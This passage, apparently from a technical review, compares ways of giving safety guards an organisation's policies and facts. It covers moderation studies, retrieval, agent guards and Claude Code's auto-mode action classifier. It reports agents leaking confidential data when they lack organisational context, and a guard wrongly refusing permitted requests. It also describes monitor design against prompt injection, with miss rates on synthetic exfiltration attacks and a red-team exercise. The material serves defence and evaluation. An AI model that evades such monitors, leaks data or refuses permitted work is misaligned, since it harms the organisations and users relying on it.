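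Piao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a guard, SafeGuard-VL-RL, on the same data used for supervised fine-tuning of an existing guard, QwenGuard-7B. Averaged over the five policies, SafeGuard-VL-RL scored 45.6, QwenGuard 32.8 and the untuned model 48.7. Reinforcement learning lowered the score less than supervised fine-tuning did, but neither guard followed new policies as well as the untuned model. A version trained on pairs of edited images reached 49.4, which is too close to 48.7 to count as an improvement. The clearer benefit of reinforcement learning was in general ability. On four tests unrelated to safety, SafeGuard-VL-RL kept the untuned model's average of about 57, while QwenGuard averaged 36.0.

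Other studies also found small or uneven gains from reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues' reinforcement learning stage raised AdaGuard-8B's accuracy on DynaBench from 74.8% to 76.8%, but lowered AdaGuard-4B's from 72.6% to 71.8%. These are single runs, and the evaluation procedure changed slightly between the stages. Song and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a version of their 7B guard that reasons in writing before it answers, and its average F1 rose only from 64.0 to 64.6. That version was already 9 points behind the one that answers directly, so the written reasoning seems to have lowered F1 by more than reinforcement learning raised it.

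Hoover and colleagues found the opposite for reasoning, but only on unfamiliar subjects. They trained Qwen3-4B on DynaBench data with labels alone, and then with written reasoning and reinforcement learning added. The DynaBench score barely changed (75.9 and 75.4), but the score on WildGuard, whose safety rules were not in the training data, rose from 53.2 to 68.0. Because they added reasoning and reinforcement learning together, we can't tell which helped.

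## Studies of platform posts comparing written rules with labelled examples

Language models wrote or labelled most of the test cases in the experiments so far. Posts from a real platform, labelled by people, give a better idea of the errors an operator would see. Researchers have also used such posts to compare written rules with labelled examples as context.

### How the Bluesky study worked

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared written rules with labelled examples, using posts from Bluesky, a social network whose posts and moderation labels are public. They collected four sets of 1,000 posts, many with images.

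| Set | How the researchers chose the posts | Share that people judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Equal numbers from each month, March to December 2025 | 2.7% |
| Moderated | Posts that Bluesky had labelled, balanced across nine labels such as "porn", "threat" and "rude" | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | For each moderated post, a very similar post that Bluesky had not labelled | 34.6% |
| Safe | Posts from verified news, science, academic, government and charity accounts | 0.0% |

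Two of the researchers labelled every post independently, using Bluesky's published definitions, and a third settled most of the disagreements. None of them was a professional moderator, and they judged each post without the thread around it. They agreed well overall but initially disagreed about 31 of the random posts, more than the number they finally judged unsafe. Scores on that set therefore depend heavily on how they resolved those cases.

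The written instructions had three parts: 242 words defining the labels, 1,574 words of community guidelines explaining the reasons for moderation, and 1,198 words of detailed rules on what each label covers and excludes. Models received the definitions alone, with either of the other parts, or with both. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers reconstructed the detailed rules from its transparency report and the documentation of the image classifier it uses.

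In the other half of the study, models received the short definitions, ten past posts for each label, and ten safe posts from the organisational accounts. The labels on the past posts were Bluesky's own decisions. The researchers chose the examples in three ways: at random, by taking the most typical posts for each label ("prototypical"), or by taking the posts most similar to the one under review ("contextual").

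### Results with rules and with examples

The table gives F1 with the full written policy and with prototypical examples, which worked best for most models.

| Model and context | Random | Near-moderated | Moderated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, rules | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, examples | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 4 31B, rules | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 4 31B, examples | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
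| GPT-5.6 Terra, rules | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, examples | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Bluesky's own system | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.91 |

For these three models, rules and examples worked about equally well. Judging by the recall figures, the set of random posts had about 24 unsafe ones. Gemini found 16 of them with either rules or examples, and the gap between its scores of 0.60 and 0.59 comes from one extra false alarm. With examples instead of rules, Gemma found about 22 of the 24, up from 16, but its false alarms rose from roughly 22 to 49. Other open models, such as the Qwen family, did worse with examples than with rules.

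More detailed instructions improved F1 by up to 25% and roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged. With only the definitions, models flagged far more random posts than people did. The detailed rules include exceptions that correct this. For example, crude language about a situation rather than a person isn't "rude". The community guidelines helped less. The full policy is about 3,000 words, several times the length OpenAI recommends for gpt-oss-safeguard, so that recommendation may not apply to large general models.

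The gains from detail were largest on random posts, smaller on near-moderated posts and minimal on moderated posts. There was little room for a gain on the moderated posts, because a system that flagged all of them would score 0.91. Bluesky's score of zero on near-moderated posts is also uninformative, because the researchers chose posts that Bluesky had left unlabelled.

Labelling the whole benchmark also cost 2.7 times as much with examples as with rules for Gemini, and 32 times as much for GPT-5.6, largely because the example posts contained images. The cost difference should be smaller for a text-only chatbot.

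Majumdar and colleagues also tested two guards. Llama Guard 4 12B had an F1 of 0.14 on random posts under its own policy and 0.24 with Bluesky's, compared with 0.44 for Llama 4 Scout, a general model from the same family. Shieldstral 3B, a policy-configurable guard, scored 0.13, compared with 0.35 for a 24B general model from the same developer. It caught 96% of violations but flagged a third of all random posts. The test may have put Shieldstral at a disadvantage because it scored each post on ten labels separately and flagged the post if any score passed 0.5, which gave ten chances for a false positive. Both guards were also much smaller than the models they were compared with.

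### Retrieving similar labelled cases

Contextual examples did worst, although they were the most relevant to each post. On average, the ten models flagged 13.6% of acceptable random posts when given prototypical examples, 17.2% with random examples and 28.7% with contextual examples. Many of these false alarms were for rudeness.

Selecting similar cases for each new input is called retrieval, and it can work much better than this. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Class-RAG*, described an early version at Meta for checking prompts to generative AI systems:

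1. Build a library of labelled prompts, each with a short explanation of its label. The main library had 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe prompts.
2. Convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for prompts with similar meanings.
3. When a new prompt arrives, compute its embedding and find the two nearest safe prompts and the two nearest unsafe ones.
4. Put these four cases, with their labels and explanations, into the classifier's input alongside the new prompt.
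5. Use the probability of "unsafe" as the score, as with Llama Guard.

Class-RAG fine-tuned a Llama 3 8B classifier to use retrieved cases, so it combines fine-tuning with context injection. DAPT also searched for similar cases, but used them as training data.

Class-RAG retrieves equal numbers of similar safe and unsafe cases. The Bluesky study's contextual condition took all its safe examples from institutions such as universities and government bodies, which may explain its false alarms. For a user's grumpy but acceptable post, the prompt would contain ten similar posts that Bluesky had labelled "rude", and the post would look more like those than like the institutional examples. An organisation that builds a case library should therefore include acceptable messages that closely resemble violations.

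### Updating the library instead of the weights

Once Class-RAG is running, an operator can change its verdicts by adding, deleting or relabelling cases in its library. Chen and colleagues say an update takes effect within minutes to hours, while retraining takes days to weeks. They tested the effect of adding cases on I2P++, a dataset unlike the classifier's training data. With the original library, Class-RAG's AUPRC was 0.229. Adding 1,691 cases from the validation portions of I2P++ and another dataset raised it to 0.791, with no change to the weights.

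That improvement probably overstates how much an update would help in practice, because the unsafe items in I2P++ are prompts for image generators, while the safe ones are captions of ordinary photographs. The new cases could have helped the classifier label captions as safe without helping it distinguish harmful prompts from similar harmless ones. On the other dataset, where Class-RAG already scored 0.917, the additions raised the score to 0.985.

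A rule can also be harder to change in a library than in a written policy. Suppose the retail bank gets permission to offer targeted support. It can add an exception to its written policy in one sentence, but its library may contain hundreds of similar suggestions labelled "block". Until someone finds and relabels them, retrieval will keep supplying examples labelled under the old policy.

*Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) describes a later system for classifying hate speech that avoids some of this work by retrieving documents for the model to apply. Updating the documents changes the classifications immediately, and teams or territories can have their own versions without retraining.

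*CHAIRO* (2026) describes a method that uses retrieved cases to create fine-tuning data. Its developers retrieved similar cases for each training example and had a language model infer a rule from them. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to generate a similar case and a rule before giving a verdict. On Aegis, average F1 was 52.9 for the untuned model, 54.7 with 32 retrieved cases in the prompt, 61.6 with ordinary fine-tuning and 68.0 with CHAIRO. On their main moderation dataset, however, a pipeline that retrieved cases and inferred rules from them beat ordinary fine-tuning by 86.9 to 83.9. CHAIRO had the best score on both datasets, but an operator can't update it by editing a case library because the model generates cases instead of retrieving them.

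### Rules and retrieved cases together

In October, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) gave models the full rules and examples at once, which the Bluesky study never did. Their paper, *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, covers two models of a new type, Jev and the open-source Laya. They define System One models as those that accept ordinary text and a task description, as a language model does, but return a typed answer directly instead of generating text word by word. The answer can be a choice from a list, a probability or a score on a scale. The name comes from the psychological term for fast, intuitive judgement.

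Two of the benchmarks supply written rules. One contains pairs of Reddit comments from the same discussion, one that broke a community rule and one that didn't. The other tests 41 policies from Facebook's rules on hate speech. A model had to name the violated rule or correctly answer that there was none. The table shows its accuracy with the complete list of rules, and then with the five most similar past cases added.

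| Model and test | Rules only | Rules and cases |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, six large Reddit communities | 52.7% | 65.1% |
| Jev, Reddit test set | 48.4% | 53.6% |
| Jev, Facebook policy | 29.4% | 51.6% |
| Laya, six large Reddit communities | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| Laya, Reddit test set | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Laya, Facebook policy | 6.2% | 15.5% |

Retrieved cases helped Jev in every test. This is good evidence that examples can add information that written rules leave out. But the absolute scores are low. Always answering "no violation" would score 50% on the Reddit tests, and the best published result for GPT-5.2 on the test set, with the surrounding discussion included, is 57.7%.

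Jev scored even higher on the Reddit test set, at 58.3%, when it had cases but no written rules. In that condition, it could choose only from rules that appeared in the retrieved cases, so it returned "no violation" much more often. It correctly cleared 90% of acceptable comments, up from 63%, but identified the right rule for only 27% of violations, down from 44%. The higher overall score therefore doesn't show that the written rules were harmful. The retrieved cases rarely included the rule that a comment had broken if it was of certain kinds, such as location-based rules, where they included it only 8% of the time. An organisation can't rely on retrieval alone for a rule that is new or seldom broken.

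Mazzoni and Failla also reused the Bluesky posts, but replaced images with written captions and gave the models no policy. Adding the five nearest labelled posts raised Jev's F1 from 73.2 to 79.1 and its AUC from 0.89 to 0.94, whereas similar examples had hurt performance in the original study. One likely reason for the difference is that this search took the nearest posts whatever their label, so an acceptable post could retrieve acceptable neighbours. The labels also came from the researchers' annotations instead of Bluesky's less reliable decisions. The F1 scores of the two studies aren't comparable, because 30% of the posts in the pooled set are unsafe.

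Jev also gives a confidence score for each choice. With retrieved cases, the score was at least 80% for about 72% of the Bluesky posts, and 94% of those verdicts were correct, compared with 87% overall. An operator could send the remaining posts to human reviewers.

Retrieval does not always help. On one dataset of offensive posts, retrieved cases led Laya to flag 97% of the posts, and its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.52, where 0.50 is chance.

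### Changes in wording and formatting

Palla and colleagues tested a common objection to context injection, that a guard's verdicts may depend on how the policy is phrased. They used 2,115 real playlist requests labelled by moderators at a large music platform. They gave GPT-4o-mini several versions of the same policy: with different punctuation, as bullet points, in concise or verbose wording, and in plain language for human annotators. They ran each version five times.

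The bullet-point version was the most accurate and the verbose version the least. The repunctuated and concise versions had almost the same average accuracy (78.90% and 78.97%) but differed within individual categories, so they must have given different verdicts on some of the same requests. Switching between plain text and data formats such as JSON also changed accuracy. Larger models were less sensitive, but two versions with similar overall accuracy still differed by about five points on hate speech with one of the most capable models.

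The poor result for verbose wording is consistent with the Bluesky study's finding that detail helps. The verbose version expressed the same policy in more words, whereas Bluesky's detailed rules added information. Average accuracy also improved when Palla and colleagues added facts and examples to their policy.

In the Bluesky study, Gemma 4, a newer model, gave 95% of random posts the same verdict at all four levels of instruction. Its verdict changed for the other 5%, which is a large share because it is about twice the share of posts that were actually unsafe. The prompts differed in content as well as wording, so the figure can't isolate the effect of phrasing.

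### Disagreement between fine-tuned classifiers

Fine-tuning doesn't remove this kind of arbitrariness. Training involves random choices, such as the starting values of some weights, and a number called the random seed determines these choices. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, fine-tuned toxicity classifiers repeatedly, changing only the seed. The classifiers had similar average accuracy, but the verdict on about 30% of texts could change with the seed.

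The classifiers sometimes disagreed even when human annotators had been unanimous, so ambiguous texts can't account for all of the disagreement. Verdicts depended on the random seed more often for texts on LGBTQ topics than for texts tagged as misogynistic or misandrist. A company that retrains its classifier every month could therefore start blocking messages it used to allow, without changing its policy or losing average accuracy.

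The 30% figure is the share of texts whose verdict can vary across a whole group of classifiers, and any two of them would normally disagree on fewer. The classifiers were also small models based on RoBERTa, which dates from 2019. Palla and colleagues don't report what share of individual verdicts changed with the wording, so the two studies can't establish which method is less stable.

After editing a prompt or retraining a model, an operator can run the old and new versions on the same cases and inspect every verdict that changed, because many verdicts can flip while the average stays the same. For prompts, Palla and colleagues also recommend recording each edit and the reason for it. Disagreement between wordings can also expose ambiguities in the policy, as it did in CoPE's procedure.

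### Differences from company chatbots and agents

Bluesky's labels cover familiar harms, such as pornography and threats, that general models can already recognise fairly well. These models are less likely to predict a ban on investment recommendations, especially one that exempts replies with a disclosure. Detailed rules and examples may therefore matter more for a company's policy than they did on Bluesky.

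Companies also have fewer past decisions to use as examples than platforms do. Bluesky's moderation service labelled 11.9 million posts in ten months, while a new chatbot starts with none. The bank could write its own examples, but it would have to guess what customers will ask.

The posts in the Bluesky study were also judged in isolation, which wouldn't work for many chatbot replies. "Yes, I'd do it before Thursday" is harmless in a conversation about booking a restaurant but a violation in one about buying Acme shares. A retrieval system that searched for similar replies without their conversations could return the wrong precedents.

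For agents, similar wording can be even more misleading. A command that copies a file to the company's storage bucket and one that copies it to a stranger's would have almost identical embeddings, so the nearest precedent could lead the guard to approve a leak. A leak would also be harder to undo than a missed post, which a platform can remove later.

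## Agent classifiers and the facts they need about an organisation

Even with a clear rule such as "Do not send data outside the company", a guard needs more information to decide whether to allow an email to John Chen, who may be an employee, an outside lawyer or someone who left last month. *Organizational Context for the Enterprise Security Brain* (2026) counts a fact as part of an organisation's context if two identically configured systems could deserve different security judgements because of it. For example, two storage buckets may have the same settings, but one holds customer records and the other holds test data.

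### Violations that an agent can't see

In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (April 2026), Wu and Gong at Atlassian study what happens when an agent lacks such facts. They call an action a policy-invisible violation if it meets four conditions:

1. The user asked for it.
2. It is well formed and makes sense in the conversation.
3. Nothing that the agent's tools have returned reveals the facts that the policy depends on.
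4. It breaks the organisation's policy.

In one example, a user asks an agent to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer, David Liu. The folder contains a handbook, a set-up guide and a "Team Reference Sheet", which HR had put there temporarily. The agent shares all three, but the sheet contains pay guidance that only HR and management may see.

Wu and Gong's benchmark, PhantomPolicy, has 60 violations and 60 similar but acceptable requests, all set in an invented company. The company has 30 contacts, three of them called John Chen, and 40 documents, none with "confidential" in its file name. The violations fall into eight categories, including emailing someone whose contract has expired, deleting a thread about a live legal case and sending a partner a summary that draws on a confidential report.

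Five models acted as the company's agent, with instructions to be proactive and avoid unnecessary questions. In a second run, they also received the company's general rules, but still no facts about particular people or files. The table shows how many of the 60 violations each agent committed.

| Agent | No rules | Rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini | 59 | 19 |
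| GPT-5.4 nano | 59 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 | 19 |
| All five | 95.3% | 40.7% |

The rules helped a great deal, which is surprising because the agents still couldn't know which file or person a rule applied to. The agents probably became more cautious, but Wu and Gong don't report how often the agents refused or questioned the acceptable requests. This matters because an agent that refused everything would have committed no violations. The experiment also gave the rules to the agent rather than to a separate guard, so it is only indirect evidence about guards.

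### Checking actions against company records

Wu and Gong then built Sentinel, a program that checks each action against a map of the company's people, documents, projects and groups. Suppose a user has the agent read a partner overview and an internal financial report, and then asks it to email a summary of both to Tom, who works for the partner. Sentinel proceeds as follows:

1. It allows both reads but records that the session now contains internal data.
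2. It translates the email into proposed changes to the map, in this case a flow of data from each document to Tom.
3. It makes those changes on a temporary copy.
4. It tests the copy against seven fixed rules, one of which forbids internal data from reaching an outsider.
5. It blocks the email. In less clear cases, it asks the user.

Sentinel was 93.0% accurate on the records of what the five agents did without rules. It caught 88% of violations, and 98% of its blocks were right. A check that looked only at the visible content was 68.8% accurate and caught 40% of violations. That check was deliberately simple, searching for things like dollar amounts and the word "salary", so a language model would probably have done better. Sentinel also had complete records and rules written for these eight categories.

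Its performance depended heavily on the records. In a separate test that started from perfect recall, Wu and Gong deleted people and documents at random. Average recall fell to 87% with a tenth of them missing and to 52% with half missing. Deleting only the most connected outside contact lowered recall by 23 points. The gaps caused no wrong blocks, so a company might not notice them. Wu and Gong argue that the facts usually exist already, in staff directories and document systems, and that the hard part is collecting them and keeping them current.

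Sentinel isn't a language model, so these results don't show whether a prompted guard could use the same facts. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly. Each of its 40 test scenarios has one policy and one proposed action, such as a refund, with four versions of the evidence. Two versions permit the action and two don't, for instance because a manager has withdrawn the employee's authority to issue refunds. A guard that ignored the evidence would get exactly half of the 160 cases right.

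OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3.5-27B, a general model, got all 160 cases right. Qwen3Guard, a fixed-taxonomy guard, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions, because a refund isn't harmful content. Guards can therefore apply organisational facts very well when given them, at least in short cases like these.

The models did less well when they had to combine several facts. Jing and colleagues also tested them on 1,215 requests from public examples of access-control systems, which decide who may open what. Qwen3.5-27B was right on 99.1% of them and gpt-oss-safeguard on 84.2%. Most of gpt-oss-safeguard's errors were wrong refusals: it refused 174 of the 767 permitted requests. For example, it denied a user named Diana access to an expense claim she had submitted, because it failed to apply the rules that submitters count as editors and editors count as viewers. The correct answers came from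 the access-control software itself, so a company that already runs such software could give the guard the software's answer instead of the underlying records.

### What an organisation enters in Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code's auto mode relies on facts of this kind. It lets Anthropic's coding agent work without asking the user to approve each step. Instead, a classifier, which runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, reviews actions such as shell commands and network requests. The classifier's prompt has slots for the environment, block rules and exceptions. The rest of the prompt is the same for every customer and contains instructions for judging an action's real effect and whether the user authorised it.

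According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, most organisations need to fill in only the environment slot. They write the entries in ordinary prose, as if describing their systems to a new engineer. One sample entry reads "Trusted cloud buckets: s3://acme-build-artifacts, gs://acme-ml-datasets". There are three kinds:

- Context entries describe the organisation, such as its business, its cloud provider and where it deploys software.
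- Trust entries list what counts as inside, such as internal domains, buckets and code-hosting accounts.
- Sensitivity entries say where sensitive data is, who may receive it and which systems are in live use.

By default, the classifier trusts the user's repository, which includes the working directory and the online copies of the code linked to it when the session starts, but not copies that the agent links later. It treats every other destination as external, including a new customer's own servers. Sensitivity entries have broader defaults. For example, the classifier treats any machine with "prod" in its name as a live system until the organisation names the real ones.

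A trust entry only lets the agent move data. Anthropic's *Permission modes* says that the entry doesn't cover deleting things or using credentials on the same systems. For example, the agent may be allowed to copy a file to the company's bucket but not to delete the bucket's contents.

Claude Code can also draft the entries. Its set-up command reads the project's instructions, README, configuration files and its links to online copies. It also collects the hosts, buckets and command names from the agent's recent commands, but not the user's messages. With permission, it can scan the user's command history and other repositories too. The user then accepts or rejects the whole draft and can edit individual entries afterwards. A draft based on past activity may include a server that the agent used once and shouldn't trust permanently, so the user should check the draft.

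Some organisations may need few changes. In *Running auto mode in production* (2026), published by Anthropic, Vorwerck reports that an engineering manager at Garner Health made only one adjustment, stopping auto mode from approving messages to other people. This adjustment was a rule rather than a fact about the organisation.

### Who may write the guard's context

A guard that believes whatever is in its context needs control over who writes it. Claude Code takes the classifier's settings from some places and not others:

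| Where the settings are | Who controls them | Does the classifier use them? |
|---|---|---|
| Managed settings | The organisation's administrators | Yes |
| The developer's home directory | The developer | Yes |
| Options given when a session starts | Whoever starts it | Yes |
| Settings files in the code repository | Anyone who can change the repository | No |

The classifier ignores settings in the repository because a project downloaded from a stranger could otherwise use them to add its own exceptions to the rules. The classifier does read CLAUDE.md, the project instruction file that the agent also follows, so it still receives conventions such as "never force push".

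Claude Code combines the entries from all permitted places. Developers can add entries but can't remove the administrators', though a developer's exception can override the organisation's ordinary block rules. Anthropic recommends a separate deny rule in the managed settings for actions that nobody should ever approve. This rule takes effect before the action reaches the classifier.

The agent is another source that the classifier can't fully trust. Claude Code sends the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and the results because they may contain hostile instructions. This also removes useful facts. For example, if the agent looks up whether a repository is public, the request to the classifier won't include the answer.

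Claude Code makes up for some of this by collecting facts itself. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, it checks the repository and reports to the classifier whether there is any work to lose. Organisations can also use their own programs to attach notes to a tool's results. For instance, a program could report whether a customer has signed an advisory agreement, so that the answer doesn't come from the agent.

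### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The intervals in the last column are calculated from its results.

| Test set | Cases | Error | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' real actions | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Missed | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | Missed | 5.7% | 4.4% to 7.3% |

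The second row has a wide interval because 17% of 52 is only about nine cases. The calculation uses Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual margin of error for small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 9/52, or 0.173, n is 52, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is 0.196 ± 0.102, or about 9% to 30%. This range assumes that the 52 cases are typical, but Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so harmful actions that nobody noticed are missing.

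Human review may miss even more. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. They caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers were working on practice projects, so they may have been less careful than with their own code.

Neither the original results nor this study compares the classifier with and without an organisation's entries. All the real actions came from Anthropic's own staff, so the 0.4% may be too low for a company that hasn't yet described its systems. Anthropic's documentation says that adding a company's code-hosting account and main internal services removes the most common false alarms, but gives no figures.

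A two-week exercise with Apollo Research, an AI safety company that wrote synthetic attacks on the classifier, comes closest to a comparison. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, including whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

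This is moderately good evidence that facts about the environment help. But Anthropic added new rules on handling data at the same time and doesn't report how false alarms changed. Claude Code also gathered most of the new facts automatically, so the exercise doesn't measure the value of what a customer types in. An organisation could test that itself by running the same logged actions through the classifier twice, once with its entries and once without.

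### Company policies in customer service

Some facts exist only in the conversation. An airline's policy may let an agent book a flight only after the customer has seen the details and agreed. The booking command is the same either way, so a guard given only the command can't detect whether the customer agreed.

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, put a number on this limit. (Their system, from the Korean university KAIST, is unrelated to Wen and colleagues' PolicyGuard-4B.) Let A be the proposed action, H the conversation and earlier lookups, and p(H, A) the probability that the action complies with the policy. The lowest average squared error that a guard can achieve from A alone is

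E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)]

The first term is the uncertainty that remains with the full history, and the second is the penalty for not having that history. Suppose half of all identical booking commands follow a confirmation and half don't. Then p is always 1 or 0, so the first term is zero and the second is 0.25. Fine-tuning can't reduce this penalty, because a guard without the history can do no better than predict a 50% chance of compliance every time.

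PolicyGuard therefore gives a language model the policy, a checklist generated from it, and the conversation. The model checks every action that would change the company's records. If a requirement has not been met, it blocks the action and gives the agent a next step, such as asking whether the customer wants insurance. The same researchers also built PolicyGuide, for which they turned the policy into a flowchart. Another model tracks where each request is in the flowchart and gives the agent the next required step before the agent replies to the customer.

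They tested both on τ²-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. The agents already have the policy in their prompts. The table shows the share of tasks that the agent completed correctly in all four attempts, combined from the results in PolicyGuard and *POLICYGUIDE* (2026).

| Agent and domain | No verifier | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
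| GPT-5.4, airline | 46% | 58% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, airline | 72% | 78% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, airline | 48% | 60% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4, retail | 60% | 61% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, telecom | 19% | 20% | 61% |

The airline test has only 50 tasks, so PolicyGuard's gains there were three to six tasks. In retail and telecom, it gained one task out of 114 each time.

Removing the conversation from a version of PolicyGuard that had the policy but no checklist cut the success rate on airline tasks that required a change from 26% to zero. Removing the policy text from the full version, which left the checklist and the conversation, had a smaller effect. The success rate on those tasks fell from 44% to 29%, and PolicyGuard blocked 60% of proposed changes instead of 44% because it had less information about which requirements didn't apply.

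PolicyGuide's gain in telecom is large because more than half of the telecom requirements concern the order of steps, compared with under 5% in the other two domains. An agent has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to change on their phone and then check the result. Many of these steps don't alter the company's records, so PolicyGuard never checks them.

The flowchart didn't help much without the separate model to track it. On 40 telecom tasks, the agent succeeded on 25% alone and 32.5% with the flowchart in its prompt. Adding the separate model raised success to 35% when that model had the ordinary policy text and to 67.5% when it had the flowchart. A language model produced the flowchart without retraining, but a company would have to regenerate it when its policy changed.

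Neither study tested a fine-tuned verifier. Kang, Yu and Hwang note that companies often can't fine-tune the large commercial models they use as agents, but a company could still fine-tune a small open model to act as the verifier.

### Which facts to train and which to look up

Fine-tuning can store some organisational facts in a guard's weights. How well this works depends on how often the facts change. The frequencies below are rough guesses.

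| Fact | Changes every few | Best place for it |
|---|---|---|
| The company's business and the way it names its systems | Years | Weights or prompt |
| Internal domains and code-hosting accounts | Months | Prompt |
| Staff, contractors and storage buckets | Days | Looked up in company records |
| A customer's confirmation or an employee's current authority | Minutes | Supplied with each case |

Facts in the first row are good candidates for training because the guard uses them constantly and they rarely change. Training also avoids processing them on every call. But a prompt can hold them just as accurately, so these advantages justify training only if a company is already fine-tuning its guard.

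Facts in the third row become outdated quickly. If 3% of a company's contacts change each month and it retrains its guard every quarter, almost 9% will be out of date by the next training run. Sentinel's recall fell to 87% when a similar share of its records was missing. Outdated facts could do more harm than missing ones, because the guard might confidently approve an email to a lawyer whose contract has ended. The last row can't be trained into the weights, because the answer differs from case to case.

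Some stable facts that a guard needs are too sensitive to include in its training data, such as that the "Team Reference Sheet" contains pay guidance or that a particular email thread concerns a lawsuit. Language models can memorise training text and reveal it later, and the company can't restrict facts in the weights to certain users as it can in a database. Deleting a fact may also require retraining the guard.

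Putting sensitive facts in the prompt also risks exposing them. Kang, Yu and Hwang point out that a company's privacy protections must extend to the verifier and its logs. A company can limit the exposure by looking up only what each decision requires. For the onboarding folder, the guard's prompt needs to include only the fact that David Liu may not see one of the three files, not the reason or the rest of the access list.

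Training may be more useful for teaching a guard to apply facts than for storing them. Jing and colleagues' test cases suggest a format for this, in which the action and policy stay the same but the evidence changes, and the label changes with it. AdaGuard's training data already varies the agent's actions in a similar way. No published experiment appears to have compared a guard trained like this with one that stores an organisation's facts in its weights. The licensed adviser from the first example could fine-tune its guard to recognise a recommendation and a proper disclosure, and have its software look up whether the client has signed an advisory agreement.

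## Operators' accounts and cost calculations

OpenAI gives away gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads its policy from the prompt, but advises some organisations to train a classifier instead. It has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and says the extra work may be worthwhile for complex risks. It recommends gpt-oss-safeguard when a harm is new or changing, when the subject is too nuanced for a small classifier, when an organisation has too few examples, or when speed matters less than a good label with an explanation. OpenAI's user guide gives a lower number, saying that a classifier trained on thousands of examples will probably do better. Neither document gives supporting figures, so the number of labels an organisation would need is uncertain.

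### A small classifier in front of a large one

OpenAI uses both kinds of guard in its own products. For biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers with high recall pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner checks only that content against a detailed policy. Safety Reasoner sometimes runs in the background so that the user doesn't have to wait, and OpenAI can still intervene if it finds a violation. OpenAI often launches new products with stricter policies and more computing power for Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the real risks. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computing power.

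If the small classifier costs s per message, the large guard costs g, and the small classifier passes a fraction p of messages to the large guard, the average cost per message is s + pg. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes such a system for moderating videos, in which the first stage removed 97.5% of traffic, so p was 0.025. If the large guard costs 20 times as much as the small classifier, the average cost is 1 + 0.025 × 20 = 1.5 times the small classifier's cost, instead of 20 times with the large guard alone.

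The drawback is that violations the small classifier misses never reach the large guard. If the small classifier forwards 95% of violations and the large guard catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. An operator can raise that percentage by lowering the small classifier's threshold, but then the large guard has more to check.

### Delay, hardware and choice of model

CoPE reads a policy without this two-stage arrangement. Chakrabarti and colleagues report that it answers in under 200 milliseconds on an A100 graphics processor and can run on a single, cheaper L40S. It is fast partly because it outputs a single token, without written reasoning. However, they say that a model slower than 100 milliseconds can't filter content in real time, and "under 200" doesn't show that CoPE is fast enough.

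Zentropi has since released CoPE-B-A4B, which has 25 billion weights but uses only about 4 billion for each token. ROOST, an organisation that promotes open safety tools, tested it and found it responded in well under a second on ordinary graphics processors, even with a long policy.

Companies that sell smaller guards claim shorter delays. Issacharoff (2026), in *Introducing Guardrails Trained for Your Policies*, says the vendor Alice can train a guard for a customer's policy within hours from a few labelled examples, and that the guard answers in under 100 milliseconds. The announcement gives no test results. Prem claims in *MiniGuard-v0.1* that a guard with 0.6 billion weights keeps 91% of an 8-billion-weight guard's F1 on production data, while reducing the cost per million requests from $46.93 to $15.54.

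Written reasoning can add far more delay than a policy does. In *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested an 8B model on examples from a live moderation system that processes about 12 billion tokens a day. The model had to choose the exact category from a detailed list.

| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Category list only | 46.7% | 0.29 s |
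| Category list, with reasoning | 58.1% | 3.08 s |
| Category list and ten retrieved guidance notes | 82.1% | 0.58 s |
| Both notes and reasoning | 85.6% | 3.92 s |

The notes improved accuracy much more than reasoning did, and with far less delay. But Sun and Zhang's library of notes came from about 300,000 labelled examples, so their method still required labelling. They didn't test a classifier trained on the same examples.

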